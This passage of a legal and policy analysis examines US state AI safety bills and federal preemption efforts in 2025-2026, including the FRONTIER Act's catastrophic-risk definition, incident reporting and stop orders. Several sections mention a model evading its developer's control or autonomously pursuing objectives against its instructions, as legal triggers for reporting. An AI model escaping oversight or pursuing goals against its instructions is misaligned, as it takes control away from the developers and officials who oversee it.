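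By then the text was changing. According to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), Doris told a state advisory council in April that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new language incorporated its feedback. If he was right, the administration was willing to negotiate in Tennessee over a bill much like the one it had called unfixable in Utah. But Doris was promoting the bill and had reason to present it as acceptable to the White House.

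StateScoop also reports that amendments narrowed the definition to emphasize "extreme, high-consequence harms", but does not quote the new wording. It lists a minimum of one million monthly users among the amendments, but LegiList's summary already included that minimum in March, three weeks before the House adopted any amendments. Some of the narrowing may therefore have been in the bill from the start.

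Accounts also differ on how a federal law would have affected the bill. Doris described a federal equivalence clause that would have let state officials accept a comparable federal standard for reporting incidents. CCIA described a clause that would have voided the whole act once Congress enacted an AI framework. Such a clause would have removed the definition from Tennessee law even if the federal framework was weak.

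The Tennessee House passed HB 1898 by 94 votes to 0 on April 16 (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026), a day after the Senate sent its own version, SB 2171, back to committee. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill as dead on April 24.

Senator Gregory Miller, a Republican, introduced *Senate Bill No. 474* (2026) in the Louisiana Legislature on March 31 to protect the state's infrastructure from AI. The bill keeps California's thresholds but omits radiological and nuclear weapons. So its weapons clause would not cover expert help with a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, even if the bomb could kill hundreds.

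For chemical and biological weapons, the clause is broader than California's, which covers only "creation or release". It covers "creation, synthesis, acquisition, weaponization, or release", so it would apply if a model gave expert help in stealing finished nerve agent from a stockpile. California's clause would not clearly cover that case.

The cyberattack clause covers only attacks on critical infrastructure. An unsupervised model that hacked a bank would instead fall under the next clause, which covers any felony. Loss of control counts only if the model shows "autonomous pursuit of objectives" that conflict with its instructions, so an escape caused by a simple software fault might not qualify.

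The most original provision is in the list of reportable incidents and has no equivalent in California. A developer would have 15 days to report that its model had given someone "specific and actionable technical assistance" for creating a chemical or biological weapon, if that person could not otherwise have obtained the assistance. The developer would have to report this even if nobody was hurt and the attack did not threaten 50 people. The rule would be hard to apply because the developer would have to work out what help the person could have found elsewhere.

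The bill reached the Senate floor, but senators returned it to the calendar on April 21 without a final vote, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *SB474* (2026). PRIA's *LA SB474 2026RS* (2026) lists it as failed.

### Chatbot laws that passed

In March, before these last three bills failed, Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI legislation while the White House pressed for a national standard. Standalone chatbot bills did better. Besides Nebraska's act, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review from a group that represents startups, counts at least a dozen new chatbot laws nationwide, including two in Tennessee.

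Connecticut, which Democrats control, passed SB 5, which Engine describes as regulating frontier developers and adding rules for chatbots and youth safety. Engine does not include it among the laws that follow California's template for catastrophic risk.

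## Federal efforts to override state AI laws, 2025 to mid-2026

The White House memo put pressure on Utah's legislators, but it could not have cancelled a law they had already passed. The federal government needs preemption to do that, which means federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law.

Congress can preempt state laws expressly by stating in a statute which ones it displaces. Courts can also find that a federal law implicitly preempts a state law if nobody could obey both, if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or if federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave the states no room.

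Congress can also displace only some state rules. Under floor preemption, a federal law with a casualty threshold of 100 would displace a state law with a threshold of 500, because the state law covers fewer disasters. The federal law would leave Illinois's threshold of more than 50 in force, while a full override would displace both state laws.

From mid-2025 to mid-2026, Republicans in Congress and the White House put forward three measures against state AI laws. None of the three measures contained its own definition of a catastrophe.

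### The ten-year moratorium

The House version of the federal budget bill, passed in May 2025, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or systems. It exempted laws that mainly make AI easier to deploy, laws that treat AI like any other technology, and provisions that carry criminal penalties. It had no exception for laws on weapons or catastrophes.

A law like SB 53 would therefore have been unenforceable, because it regulates AI models specifically and its penalties are civil. A state could not have made a developer publish how it tests whether its model would help someone make nerve agent, though it could still have prosecuted a person for making it. SB 53's whistleblower protections might have remained enforceable, since they govern how a company treats its staff.

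In June, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in its *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that this held $42 billion "hostage". Under Cruz's version, a state could have kept a law on catastrophic risk by giving up the money.

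On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. No state had yet enacted the definition. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Under the House version of the bill, California could not have enforced it until 2035.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until Congress passes one, tells federal agencies to act against "the most onerous and excessive" state laws. The only state law it describes is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It does not mention CBRN weapons or catastrophic risk.

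The order left every state law in force. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order relies on the president's executive powers, while lasting preemption usually comes from a statute. The order lets the Justice Department's new task force challenge state laws whether or not the Commerce Department has identified them, although the law firm expected that Commerce would have to refer a law first.

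The order does list topics to leave to the states:

- child safety;
- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

None of the named topics covers mass-casualty weapons, though the administration could have added them under the last item. The infrastructure exception might protect SB 53's planned computing cluster, CalCompute, while leaving the act's definition of catastrophe open to federal override.

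The order's exceptions limit only what the president's advisers may ask Congress to preempt. They do not restrict the task force, the Commerce Department's review or the funding conditions, so even a child-safety law could face a federal lawsuit under the order.

The review poses a more specific threat to laws like SB 53, which is mostly a disclosure law. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify, at a minimum, state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate the Constitution. Courts are usually lenient when a state makes companies disclose plain facts about their products, and stricter when it makes them express opinions. A test result is a fact, but whether it shows a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties is partly a judgment, so a company could argue that California is forcing it to speak on a disputed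 question. California could answer that each company sets its own methods and may publish whatever conclusion it honestly reaches.

The rule on truthful outputs fits these laws poorly. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is a truthful output, but SB 53 does not require developers to make their models withhold it. Minnesota's HF 4532 comes closer to such a requirement, because its ban on releasing dangerous models could in practice force a developer to make its model refuse to give the recipe.

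The order also suggests challenging state laws that burden interstate commerce. SB 53 affects companies everywhere because developers rarely build a separate model for California, but that alone is unlikely to invalidate the law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. It would also be hard to argue that SB 53 conflicts with existing federal rules, because no federal statute sets rules for assessing catastrophic risk from frontier models.

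Two other instructions could weaken these laws without a court ruling. The first requires the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the part of their broadband money left over for purposes other than building networks. Agencies must also consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such a law while it receives the money. The second requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace much of SB 53, but the FCC's legal authority to adopt one is doubtful because Congress created the commission to regulate communications, not AI models.

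### What the agencies have targeted

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department staff memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its first case was against Colorado's law. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

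Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day and that the court blocked it three days later. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection by requiring and allowing discrimination by race, sex and religion. This success would be hard to repeat against California's SB 53, because its catastrophe definition counts deaths, injuries and property damage regardless of who the victims are.

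In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither case concerns frontier safety.

The Commerce Department's review was due on March 11, 2026, but the department had not published it by June 22, when Jung wrote. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were therefore not on any official list of onerous laws. The FCC was also waiting, because its deadline runs from the review's publication. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reports that two Republican congressmen, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the commerce secretary on February 19 asking him to include the Colorado law and New York's RAISE Act on the list. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, they argue that existing laws of general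 application already protect consumers from many AI risks.

The funding threat has also remained vague. The federal agency that runs the broadband program said in February that it was trying to narrow the meaning of "onerous", according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026), and the agency's guidance was still pending in May. The agency also postponed separate guidance on how states could spend the leftover money (StateScoop, 2026). Several months later, Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) still listed the use of that money as an open question.

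The threat seems to have worked better on legislators considering a bill than on states that already had a law. The headline about Louisiana indicates that it helped stop AI bills there. But Illinois went ahead with SB 315, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) missed its deadline too, but later published a draft of the policy statement the order required. The FTC (2026) argues that companies might be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends, and that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with federal rules. It names Colorado's law as an example. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reads the draft as not objecting to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. The FTC would probably not object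 to a model refusing to help with a nerve agent either, especially if the developer discloses this.

### The White House's recommendations to Congress

The administration published its legislative proposals on March 20, 2026. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls them a direct follow-up to the December order. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It would exempt laws of general application, zoning laws and rules for a state's own use of AI. The exceptions again do not include catastrophic risk or CBRN weapons.

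The framework also proposes that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which would override much of SB 53, including its rules on models used only inside a company. The effect on duties that begin when a model is released is less clear. A state could argue that requiring a published safety report regulates a product on the market, and that summarising tests the company has already run is not an undue burden, a term the framework does not define.

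Another proposal would forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This is directly relevant to the weapons clause because a person who uses a model to make a chemical weapon is almost always committing a crime. SB 53 would probably survive, since California fines a company for failing to publish or follow its framework or to make required reports, whether or not an attack occurs. Minnesota's HF 4532 would be more vulnerable because it would let a poisoner's victims sue the developer of the model the poisoner used.

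The proposal resembles the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 but lacks that bill's exceptions for recklessness and smaller attacks. However, "penalize" could mean only fines, not damages paid to victims. The White House's text is also inconsistent on negligence. It would seem to preserve negligence law, since that law applies to everyone, yet victims could use it to make a careless developer pay for someone else's crime.

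The table applies the three measures to particular state rules. The moratorium column refers to the House version.

| State rule | Moratorium | Executive order | March 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reporting catastrophic risk from models used internally | Overridden | In force, but open to challenge | Overridden |
| Publishing a safety report when a model is released | Overridden | In force, but open to challenge as compelled speech | Unclear |
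| Reporting a critical safety incident | Overridden | In force unless a valid FCC standard conflicts with it | Unclear |
| Minnesota's proposed ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Overridden | Open to challenge if enacted | Probably overridden |
| An ordinary criminal ban on making CBRN weapons | Spared | Not targeted | Spared |

The White House's case for keeping states out of AI development rests partly on national security. This argument is serious for CBRN weapons, because federal agencies hold classified knowledge about them that state attorneys general lack. The framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. But it would not require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk, publish the results or report incidents, and it opposes creating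 a new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress enacted only these proposals, it would remove much of the states' system for disclosing catastrophic risk without creating a federal one.

### The states' answer: federal equivalence clauses

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a model for other states "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the law's federal equivalence clause, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and if it breaks them it violates California law. New York has a similar clause.

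Both clauses cover only incident reporting. A developer that used them would still have to publish its safety framework and risk assessments under state law.

Illinois's clause reaches the whole act but is harder to satisfy. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 sets out the procedure:

1. The state's emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general, identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets three conditions. Its incident-reporting rules must be substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. It must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act. It must also require large developers to undergo independent audits, again under requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.
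2. The agency designates the document on its website.
3. A developer declares to the agency that it intends to comply with the act by following the federal document.
4. The developer then counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. It can withdraw its declaration later.
5. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates Illinois law.
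6. If the document stops meeting the conditions, the agency must update its guidance.

The audit condition matches SB 315's own audit requirement. If Congress required published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, but no audits, and left state laws in place, California could accept the federal reports in place of its own. Illinois could not accept the frameworks or the reports, because its agency can designate a document only if the document meets every condition. This would be true even in 2027, a year before Illinois's own audits begin.

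The condition also seems stricter than Illinois's own audit requirement. A federal audit would have to cover incident reporting, which is not in the section of SB 315 that the state's audits cover. The agency might resolve this by accepting any federal audit as broad as the state's.

The Illinois clause would also make the state's definition a benchmark for federal law. If a federal statute covered only attacks that could kill at least 1,000 people, a developer following it could ignore a risk of 200 deaths. The agency would then have good reason to find that the federal statute was not substantially equivalent. California's wording is looser because it requires only that the federal document be intended to address catastrophic risk.

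A federal guidance document can qualify even if it is voluntary under federal law. Once a developer had chosen to follow it under the Illinois procedure, departing from it would violate the Illinois act, so the state could enforce guidance that the federal government could not.

These clauses reduce duplication, but they do not protect state laws from preemption. They let state officials decide whether a federal standard is good enough, but officials have that power only while the state law is in force. If Congress expressly displaced SB 315, developers would no longer need Illinois's approval to follow a weaker federal standard.

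## The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long favored preemption, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike earlier attempts to override state AI laws, the draft would have added a version of California's definition of "catastrophic risk" to federal law. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

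On July 23 they introduced a reworked version of the frontier safety provisions as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Its definition of catastrophe is closer to California's than the draft's was. The bill would override fewer state laws than the draft, but the override would not expire. The definition would also help determine which state laws remain in force and when the federal government can shut down a model.

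### The two federal definitions

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk", with the same thresholds and causes in the same order. It also keeps the phrase "theft by false pretense". The last cause is a model evading the control of "such developer", but the definition has not mentioned a developer before that point, which suggests that the drafters cut down a longer sentence.

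The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), put back most of what the draft had left out.

| | California SB 53 | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | "Expert-level assistance" | Assistance "that is not publicly available" | Same as the draft |
| Weapons covered | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN and cyber |
| Causal link | Developer's activity will "materially contribute" | Harm "as a result of" what the model does | Same as SB 53 |
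| Single-incident rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate public-information exclusion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost share value excluded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lawful federal activity excluded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft was broader than SB 53 because it left out the single-incident rule, so victims of unrelated attacks could have been counted together. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions this omission but not the new wording of the weapons clause.

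The draft's causal test was probably narrower than California's. Courts often read the draft's phrase "as a result of" to mean that the harm would not have happened otherwise. California's test is material contribution, which a model can make even to an attack that would have happened without it.

The July bill also borrows from Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker had signed 17 days earlier. Like the Illinois law, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the draft. Its yearly compliance audit also closely follows the Illinois one.

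The July print seems to contain an error in the computing threshold for a frontier model, which it gives as 10 × 26 operations, or 260. The sponsors' summary gives 10^26.

### Help that is "not publicly available"

The weapons clauses in the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act depend on whether the public can already get the help a model gives, while SB 53's clause depends on how good that help is.

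Suppose a user with no training wants to make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people and turns to a model for help. Every fact the model gives him has been published somewhere, but the facts are spread over hundreds of documents, some of which are wrong. The model picks out the reliable ones, resolves the contradictions and explains how the pieces fit together, which no public source does.

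SB 53 would treat this as expert-level help if choosing and combining the material takes a specialist's judgment. The developer would then rely on the exclusion for public information, but a worked-out answer is not much like hundreds of scattered documents.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the test would be whether the *assistance* was publicly available, and nobody would have to show that it was expert. The natural answer is that it was not publicly available, because a library may hold all the documents but does not sort them for someone planning a poisoning. The developer could reply that anyone with enough patience could have sorted them, so the model saved time but supplied nothing new. The July bill also contains California's exclusion, so the developer could then make nearly the same argument about the information.

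The help probably counts under both texts. The case is somewhat easier under the federal wording, which removes a dispute about expertise but leaves the harder one about what "public" means.

SB 53 probably does not cover model-written emails that a poisoner uses to win over a chemical supplier, though Utah's HB 286 could have. Those emails are not publicly available, so the FRONTIER Act could cover them if they contributed materially to a large enough attack.

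The July bill's weapons clause may be narrower than California's when several models can give the same help. SB 53 does not let a developer cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. The July bill repeats that rule in its exclusion but not in its weapons clause. The first company to release a model that gives expert help with a weapon would be covered, but if anyone can download that model for free, later developers could argue that such help is now publicly available and that their own models do not meet the clause.

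Taken to its extreme, this argument would make a model's help count as publicly available once the model is released. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would rule that out, since it describes the clause as covering assistance "not otherwise publicly available", but the word "otherwise" does not appear in the clause itself. A court could infer from the exclusion that Congress did not want chatbots to count as public sources anywhere in the definition. A developer would answer that Congress knew how to write that rule and left it out of the weapons clause.

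### Cyber weapons

The July bill partly fills the largest gap in the California wording by adding cyber weapons. The California wording does not cover a model's help with a ransomware attack that a gang directs. The FRONTIER Act would count that help if it was not publicly available and was used to develop or release a cyber weapon, and if the attack could cross the casualty or damage threshold.

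A model that found an unknown flaw in hospital software and wrote code to exploit it would be a clear example. A model that only drafted the ransom note would not be one, because the note is not part of developing or releasing the weapon. Many cases would fall between these two, and the bill does not define a cyber weapon. Security staff test their own networks with many of the tools that criminals use to break in, so a court would have to decide whether such a tool is a weapon because of what it can do or because of how it is used.

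*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces Trahan's support for the June draft to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April. Yet the draft covered cyberattacks only when a model carried them out with no meaningful human oversight, so it would not have covered an attack by a criminal who used a model like Mythos as a skilled assistant.

### How the definition sets the reach of preemption

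The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It did not link this preemption to catastrophic risk. It would have left in place laws of general application, common-law remedies and rules about what happens after deployment.

The draft's preemption covered much more than frontier safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a document from Trahan's office that listed the laws the draft would displace, including a California law on publishing summaries of training data. The document called the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

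Bullock expected courts to read the draft more broadly still. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. By the same reasoning, a state rule about offering chatbots could count as a rule about developing them if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock said he would accept "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress replaced state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects.

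Section 9 of the July bill comes close to that. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

- disclosing how a developer manages catastrophic risks, what its tests for them found, or facts about a model that relate to them;
- outside audits, evaluations or certifications that relate to catastrophic risks;
- reporting safety and security incidents to a government body.

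The rules on disclosure and audits both depend on the defined term, so widening the definition also widens preemption. Cyber weapons are the clearest example. If the bill had kept California's list of weapons, a state could still have required developers to publish how they test whether their models can help people run cyberattacks. Adding cyber weapons to the federal list reserves most of that subject for the federal government. A longer list of causes gives developers more to disclose under either a state law or the FRONTIER Act, but under the FRONTIER Act it also leaves states less to regulate.

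Under the casualty threshold, a state could require developers to disclose the risk of a chemical attack that might hurt 40 people, but not of one that might hurt 60. The disclosure rules in a bill like Minnesota's HF 4532, which has a threshold of 25 casualties, might be enforceable only for attacks with 25 to 50 victims. Even this narrow requirement could be hard to defend, because the same tests would usually reveal the risks of both smaller and larger attacks, and the developer would argue that any disclosure about those tests relates to catastrophic risk.

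The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only risks from frontier models, but section 9 refers to any "AI model" and any company that builds one. If a state required safety reports for specialised biology models below the computing threshold, their developers might claim the protection of section 9 despite having none of the federal duties. The state would have the better argument, because the bill's definition excludes risks from such models.

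On that reading, a federal official could also return some power to the states. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing threshold by regulation. Models that fell below the new threshold would drop out of the definition, and states could again regulate the disclosure of those models' risks. Only Congress could change the casualty threshold or the list of causes.

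The table compares how the two texts would affect particular state rules. It assumes that section 9 applies to existing laws, which the sponsors intend but the wording does not settle.

| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety frameworks and risk summaries | Displaced | Displaced |
| Illinois's yearly outside audit | Probably displaced | Displaced |
| California's training-data summaries | Displaced | Kept, unless the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk |
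| Minnesota's proposed ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Probably displaced | Not expressly displaced |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Unclear | Probably kept |
| Ordinary negligence law | Kept | Kept |

The Minnesota row is surprising because Section 9 lists disclosure, outside assessment and reporting, but not bans on release. A state could apparently forbid a company to release a dangerous model but not require it to publish a report about the danger. A developer could still argue that such a ban obstructs the federal scheme and is therefore impliedly preempted. The ban would have been more clearly at risk under the June draft, which defined development to include deciding before release whether a model was safe enough.

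If SB 53's whistleblower protections survived, California would keep the law's second copy of the definition, which helps protect companies' employees, but lose the copy that governs what companies publish.

Section 9 would also have preempted the part of a law like Utah's HB 286 that requires public safety plans for catastrophic risks. The part that requires child protection plans could have stayed, because Section 9 exempts rules that protect minors from AI.

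### "New substantive obligations" and "catastrophic harm"

The bill does not define a "new" obligation. If the word means an obligation that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, then SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive, because all three are already law. If it means an obligation beyond those in the federal bill, states could keep enforcing duties that match the federal ones but nothing stricter.

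The sponsors plainly want neither result. Their summary describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. Section 9 also bars states from enforcing such laws, not just adopting them, which is consistent with an intent to displace existing ones. But judges start with the words of a statute, and many give a sponsor's summary little weight. California could argue that a court must give the word "new" some effect. If the sponsors want to displace the three laws, they could delete the word.

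It is also unclear what counts as "substantive." A duty to report an incident clearly does. A rule that the developer must send a copy of its federal report to a state office might be only procedural, and the bill already lets state attorneys general sign up to receive such reports. Companies would probably argue that any extra recipient or earlier deadline is a new obligation, and states would argue that it is only procedural.

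The definition limits incident reporting less than any other part of section 9. Reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including stolen weights, loss of control, failed safeguards and the use of a model to cause or materially contribute to "catastrophic harm". The bill doesn't define "catastrophic harm". The obvious reading is harm that crosses the thresholds for catastrophic risk and arises from one of the listed causes, but the ordinary meaning of the term would also include an attack that kills 40 people.

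The choice matters because the federal duty to report harm uses the defined term. Under the broader reading of "catastrophic harm", a state could not make a developer report an attack that killed 40 people. The developer would have no federal duty to report it either, unless the attack also involved something like stolen weights or a loss of control.

Even the narrow reading might not help the state, because the word "including" suggests that the listed incidents are only examples. Read literally, the clause could block a state from requiring a report when a chatbot's advice kills one adult. But the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", and a later reference to "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm suggest a narrower meaning. Defining catastrophic harm and limiting the clause to the listed incidents would remove most of the doubt.

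The bill could also end the state duties before the federal ones begin. Large developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, but Section 9 has no similar delay.

### Stop orders

None of the three state laws lets officials halt a model because it poses a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would work as follows:

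1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
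4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The trigger may cover catastrophes that are still years away. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The words "present or impending" describe the risk, and the bill does not mention when the harm would occur. Suppose tests show that a model can give non-public help with a biological weapon that would take two years to build. The foreseeable and material risk of an attack arguably exists as soon as the model is available. A developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might well agree.

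In other ways the definition restricts the power tightly. The secretary could not use it against a model that was likely to help someone kill 30 people, even if the attack was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this limit with the bill's incident reports, most of which are required even when no harm has occurred. The government would learn about a model that escaped its developer's control, but could stop it under this section only if the escape posed a risk above the threshold.

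Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticised that decision because it gave the company no due process, whether or not the danger was real. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to use the stop-order procedure to act on the same sort of cyber risk if it met the definition.

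The addition of cyber weapons would extend both the new power and the new protection for developers to models that help human hackers, which California's wording would have excluded. The protection would still have a gap, because officials who gave a different reason for acting, or cited a risk below the threshold, could try to use other laws.

### Outside assessors and their immunity

The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This goes beyond Illinois's compliance audit because an assessor would have to weigh, for example, a model's value to medical research against the chance that it helps someone cause an epidemic.

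If the assessor found that a model fell short and posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. In less urgent cases it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to respond in writing. The bill directs the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but does not itself require the developer to make the recommended corrections.

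In return, licensed assessors would get near-total immunity from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk that materializes. Victims could sue them only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". As in Illinois's SB 3444, the definition would give protection from liability for large disasters but not for small ones, though here only the assessor would be protected. Section 9 preserves victims' ordinary claims against the developer.

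### Supporters and critics

The strongest objection to the June draft was that it took too much power from the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". He called preemption a "generational mistake". The group would, however, accept preemption alongside a strong federal framework if it covered only the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risk.

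Bullock thought the draft had the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. He favored federal rules because he thought the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations and states mostly could not. He cited Elon Musk's company xAI, which he said complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms. A federal agency could set minimum standards that such a document would not meet. But he also expected states to pass stronger laws from 2027 onward, as the dangers became harder to deny, and the draft would have blocked many of those laws.

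The July bill addressed much of this. *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects praise for the bill, including Bullock's view that it was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". As a sponsor's press release, it is selective, but several of those it quotes also had reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said important issues remained.

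Bullock's worry about future state laws also applies to the July bill, though more narrowly. If a new danger fell outside the bill's definition, states could regulate it. But if the federal duties proved too weak, states would have to wait for Congress to strengthen them. The bill's preemption, in section 9, also has no end date, while the draft's would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

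The sponsors mainly argue that the bill would make the rules uniform. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". This argument has some force for deadlines and audits, which differ among the three state laws, but almost none for the definition of catastrophe, which the three laws already share. The bill would have introduced a second definition by changing the weapons clause.

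Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice supported the June draft in general but told Roll Call that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The July bill reduced the auditing burden by limiting full outside assessments to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Other large developers would need only the yearly compliance audit.

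In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan observed in June that the draft would nationalize the model states were developing but would give no federal agency a veto over a release. Seven weeks later the sponsors added the stop orders, which made the July bill stronger than any of the laws it was meant to displace.

### The November revision

Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, in an announcement that Targeted News Service carried. She released a section-by-section summary with it and promised the full bill text later. The revision switches to floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed.

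Under the July text, a wider federal definition preempts state law on more subjects. If the federal law set a floor instead, a wider definition would raise the minimum that state laws must meet, and states could still go further.

Someone would have to decide which rules are stricter, and the definitions make that difficult. SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on cyberattacks that people direct, but it may be stronger on weapons help that a rival's chatbot also gives. If courts compared the laws as a whole, California might lose its definition because SB 53 is weaker on cyberattacks. If they compared them duty by duty, developers might have to apply both definitions and follow whichever was stricter for each duty. The final wording will have to settle how to compare the laws and whether a lower casualty threshold counts as stricter.

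A federal floor would also make the states' federal equivalence clauses useful. The July bill requires 72-hour incident reports and yearly audits, so a law like it could come close to meeting Illinois's conditions for accepting federal rules in place of its own. However, the July version of section 9 might have left no Illinois duties for the clause to replace.

### The SAFE AI Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

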